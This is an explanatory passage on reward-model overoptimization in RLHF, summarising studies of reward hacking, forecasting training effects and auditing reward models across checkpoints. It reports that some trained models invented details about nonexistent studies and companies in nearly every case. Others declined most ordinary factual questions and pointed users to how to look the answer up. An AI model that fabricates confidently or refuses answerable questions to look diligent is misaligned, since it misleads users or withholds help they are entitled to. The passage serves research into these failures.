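The share was between 41% and 66% at the end of training. The gold score leveled off but barely fell, which the researchers attribute to the penalty for moving far from the starting model.

If the scores were jointly normal, the unmatched share would be $1 - r_{MO}$ at every stage, or 88% in the invented example. In one of the runs it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, so no single correlation measured before training could have predicted both values.

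Two of the reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, were both 79.8% accurate on held-out pairs. The researchers questioned the trained language models on 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that do not exist. Those trained on the Qwen-based reward model invented details 97% to 100% of the time. Those trained on the Llama-based one did so 17% to 30% of the time, but they also left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Neither reward model could verify facts. The Qwen-based one rewarded confident details and the Llama-based one rewarded the appearance of diligence, and the accuracy figure did not reveal this difference.

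Named cues explained only part of the unmatched gain. The researchers removed eight features from the responses, such as formatting and closing summaries, and measured how much the gap between reward and gold score shrank. Together these features accounted for 6% to 30% of the unmatched gain. Length accounted for 14% to 30%, some of which overlaps with formatting. At least half of the unmatched gain therefore came from something else. Similarly, the unexplained part of the reward score rose greatly in the invented example.

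The training method mattered too. With the Qwen-based reward model and a Qwen language model, formatting accounted for 35% of the unmatched gain after 600 steps of reinforcement learning, but for none of it when the system only selected among the starting model's responses. Unlike selection, reinforcement learning can change how the model writes.

These experiments also rely on gold models, though two language models from an unrelated family agreed with the gold scores on about 86% of pairs. The trained models are small, and larger ones might exploit different features.

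### When an error helps

Reinforcement learning can also break the link between how inaccurate a reward model is and how much damage it does. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze a simplified form of training with one prompt and exact calculations. In the simplest case, training pushes a response up or down at the rate

$$P(\text{response}) \times (\text{its reward} - \text{average reward})$$

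A common, fairly good response can therefore gain much faster than a rare, excellent one. In the invented numbers below, a faulty reward model scores the mediocre response the same as the bad one.

| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Push with true reward | Push with faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1% | 1 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 30% | 0.8 | 0.372 | −0.006 |
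| Bad | 69% | −1 | −0.386 | −0.014 |

Training on the true reward initially pushes up the mediocre response about 26 times as strongly as the excellent one. Shang and colleagues prove that training can then stall near the mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time if the excellent one is rare enough. The faulty reward pushes up only the excellent response, so training reaches it sooner, even though the faulty reward's correlation with the true reward is only 0.17.

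The same fault would do serious harm in a system that selects the best of 16 responses. The excellent response is missing from 85% of these sets of 16, and in those sets the faulty reward gives no basis for choosing a mediocre response over a bad one. The selected response would have an average true reward of −0.24, compared with 0.82 if the system selected by the true reward.

Other errors do little harm. A response that scores below average will generally lose probability anyway, so its exact score makes little difference. Errors on very rare responses also have little effect on reinforcement learning in this analysis, but they can matter immediately in selection. If a bad response had a probability of 1% and the highest score, it would appear in 15% of sets of 16 and be selected whenever it appeared.

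Shang and colleagues then trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, treating another reward model's scores as the truth. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement after training stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A modified accuracy measure, which ignores errors on responses that score below the average, usually predicted the improvement better but still not well. Accuracy on the prompts used in training predicted the improvement better than accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2, as the principle of representative design would suggest.

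The effect of a reward error also depends on the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* shows that, in ideal training with a penalty of strength $\lambda$, an error of $\Delta r$ in the difference between two responses' rewards multiplies their relative odds by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$. An error of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 7.4 when $\lambda$ is 0.05, but by only 1.2 when $\lambda$ is 0.5. The earlier ranking of repairs by correlation is therefore a reasonable guide for mild selection, but a developer who uses reinforcement learning needs to test the repairs by training.

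### Forecasting the first steps

Some of this can be forecast from the current model's responses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, asked what happens when a developer changes a reward model partway through training. Their theory predicts that each feature will change in proportion to its covariance with the change in reward, among responses to the same prompt:

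$$\text{change in feature} \approx \kappa \times \text{Cov}(\text{feature}, \text{change in reward})$$

Here $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the training. The researchers made eight altered reward models that gave more or less reward than before for headings, lists, closing summaries or links to resources, and did 54 training runs. They excluded two of the models because responses became extremely long. For the other six, the forecast explained 82% of the change in headings, lists and length after 200 steps.

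A rival forecast based on the features' causal effects on the score, measured by deleting them from responses, explained only 50%. It failed mainly on length, where it explained 7% of the change, compared with 84% for the covariance forecast. The recipe example shows why. If a reward model scores only completeness, and completeness correlates with length at 0.9, training will at first make recipes longer even though length has no effect on the score. Brunswik's simple correlation between a cue and the judgments therefore predicts the first effects of training better than a regression weight or a causal effect does.

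The forecast stopped holding sooner when the researchers applied it to the gap between reward and gold score. It ranked the six reward models almost perfectly after 20 to 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but by steps 160 to 200 the correlation was −0.77. A developer who tested these changes with short runs would have chosen the wrong ones. The ranking did not reverse when the researchers replaced the reward model with one of three generally better ones, so the problem may be limited to certain kinds of change. All the runs used one small language model.

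### Repeating the analysis during training

The developer can check whether the diagnosis still holds by repeating the lens analysis at several checkpoints during training. Each time, the developer can draw new responses from the current model, score them with the reward model, record their cues, have raters compare some of them and measure the outcome for a sample. A fixed reward model gives the old responses the same scores as before, so any change in the statistics comes from the new responses, the raters or the outcome measure.

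If fidelity falls but the raters' achievement holds steady, the reward model is probably scoring responses that its training did not cover, and new comparisons should help. If the raters' achievement falls, new comparisons would train the reward model to repeat the raters' new mistakes. If adding squared terms raises $R_O$, this suggests that a cue has moved into a range where more of it no longer helps.

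In the forecasting study, Wang and colleagues recommend recalculating the covariances at a checkpoint. When they did this 400 steps after reducing the reward for formatting, the incentive had doubled in one setting and changed sign in another. They could not predict these changes beforehand.

New labels do reduce overoptimization. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the cycle of labeling, reward model training and language model training four times, using a gold reward model in place of human raters. In the most successful version, each round added labels for the latest language model's responses, retrained the reward model on all the labels so far and restarted training from the original language model. The gap between reward and gold score narrowed with each round, but the gains leveled off after three rounds and some overoptimization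 remained. Language models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. Because the gold model's scoring stayed fixed, the experiment does not test whether human raters would judge later responses as well as earlier ones.

To avoid the time it takes to collect new labels, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reweight the existing training data to reflect the current model's responses. They report a more accurate reward model and a better final language model. However, reweighting cannot supply comparisons for kinds of response that never appeared in the original data.

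Fresh responses can also mislead the analyst. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider tasks with two requirements, such as a math answer that must be correct and in a given format. If *q* is the share of failed answers that nevertheless have the right format, a perfect format checker predicts success with an AUC of

$$1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

Before training, *q* was 0.16 and the AUC was 0.92. After training, nearly all failed answers had the right format, so *q* was 0.96 and the AUC fell to 0.52, almost the same as guessing. The checker was still perfect, but the responses now contained few failures it could detect.

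The same thing can happen to any cue. Once nearly every recipe is complete, completeness hardly varies, its correlation with the outcome shrinks, and the analyst can no longer tell whether it affects the reward model's scores. Retraining the reward model on these new responses might then make it worse. In experiments with ECG data, Cieślak and Łubiński found that such retraining made a checker worse at detecting failures that had become rare, and that keeping those failures in the training data prevented this.

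A developer therefore needs two samples of responses at each checkpoint. Fresh responses show how the reward model and raters perform on the chatbot's current output. A fixed set that includes earlier failures, such as recipes with missing steps, shows whether the reward model would still give them low scores if they came back.
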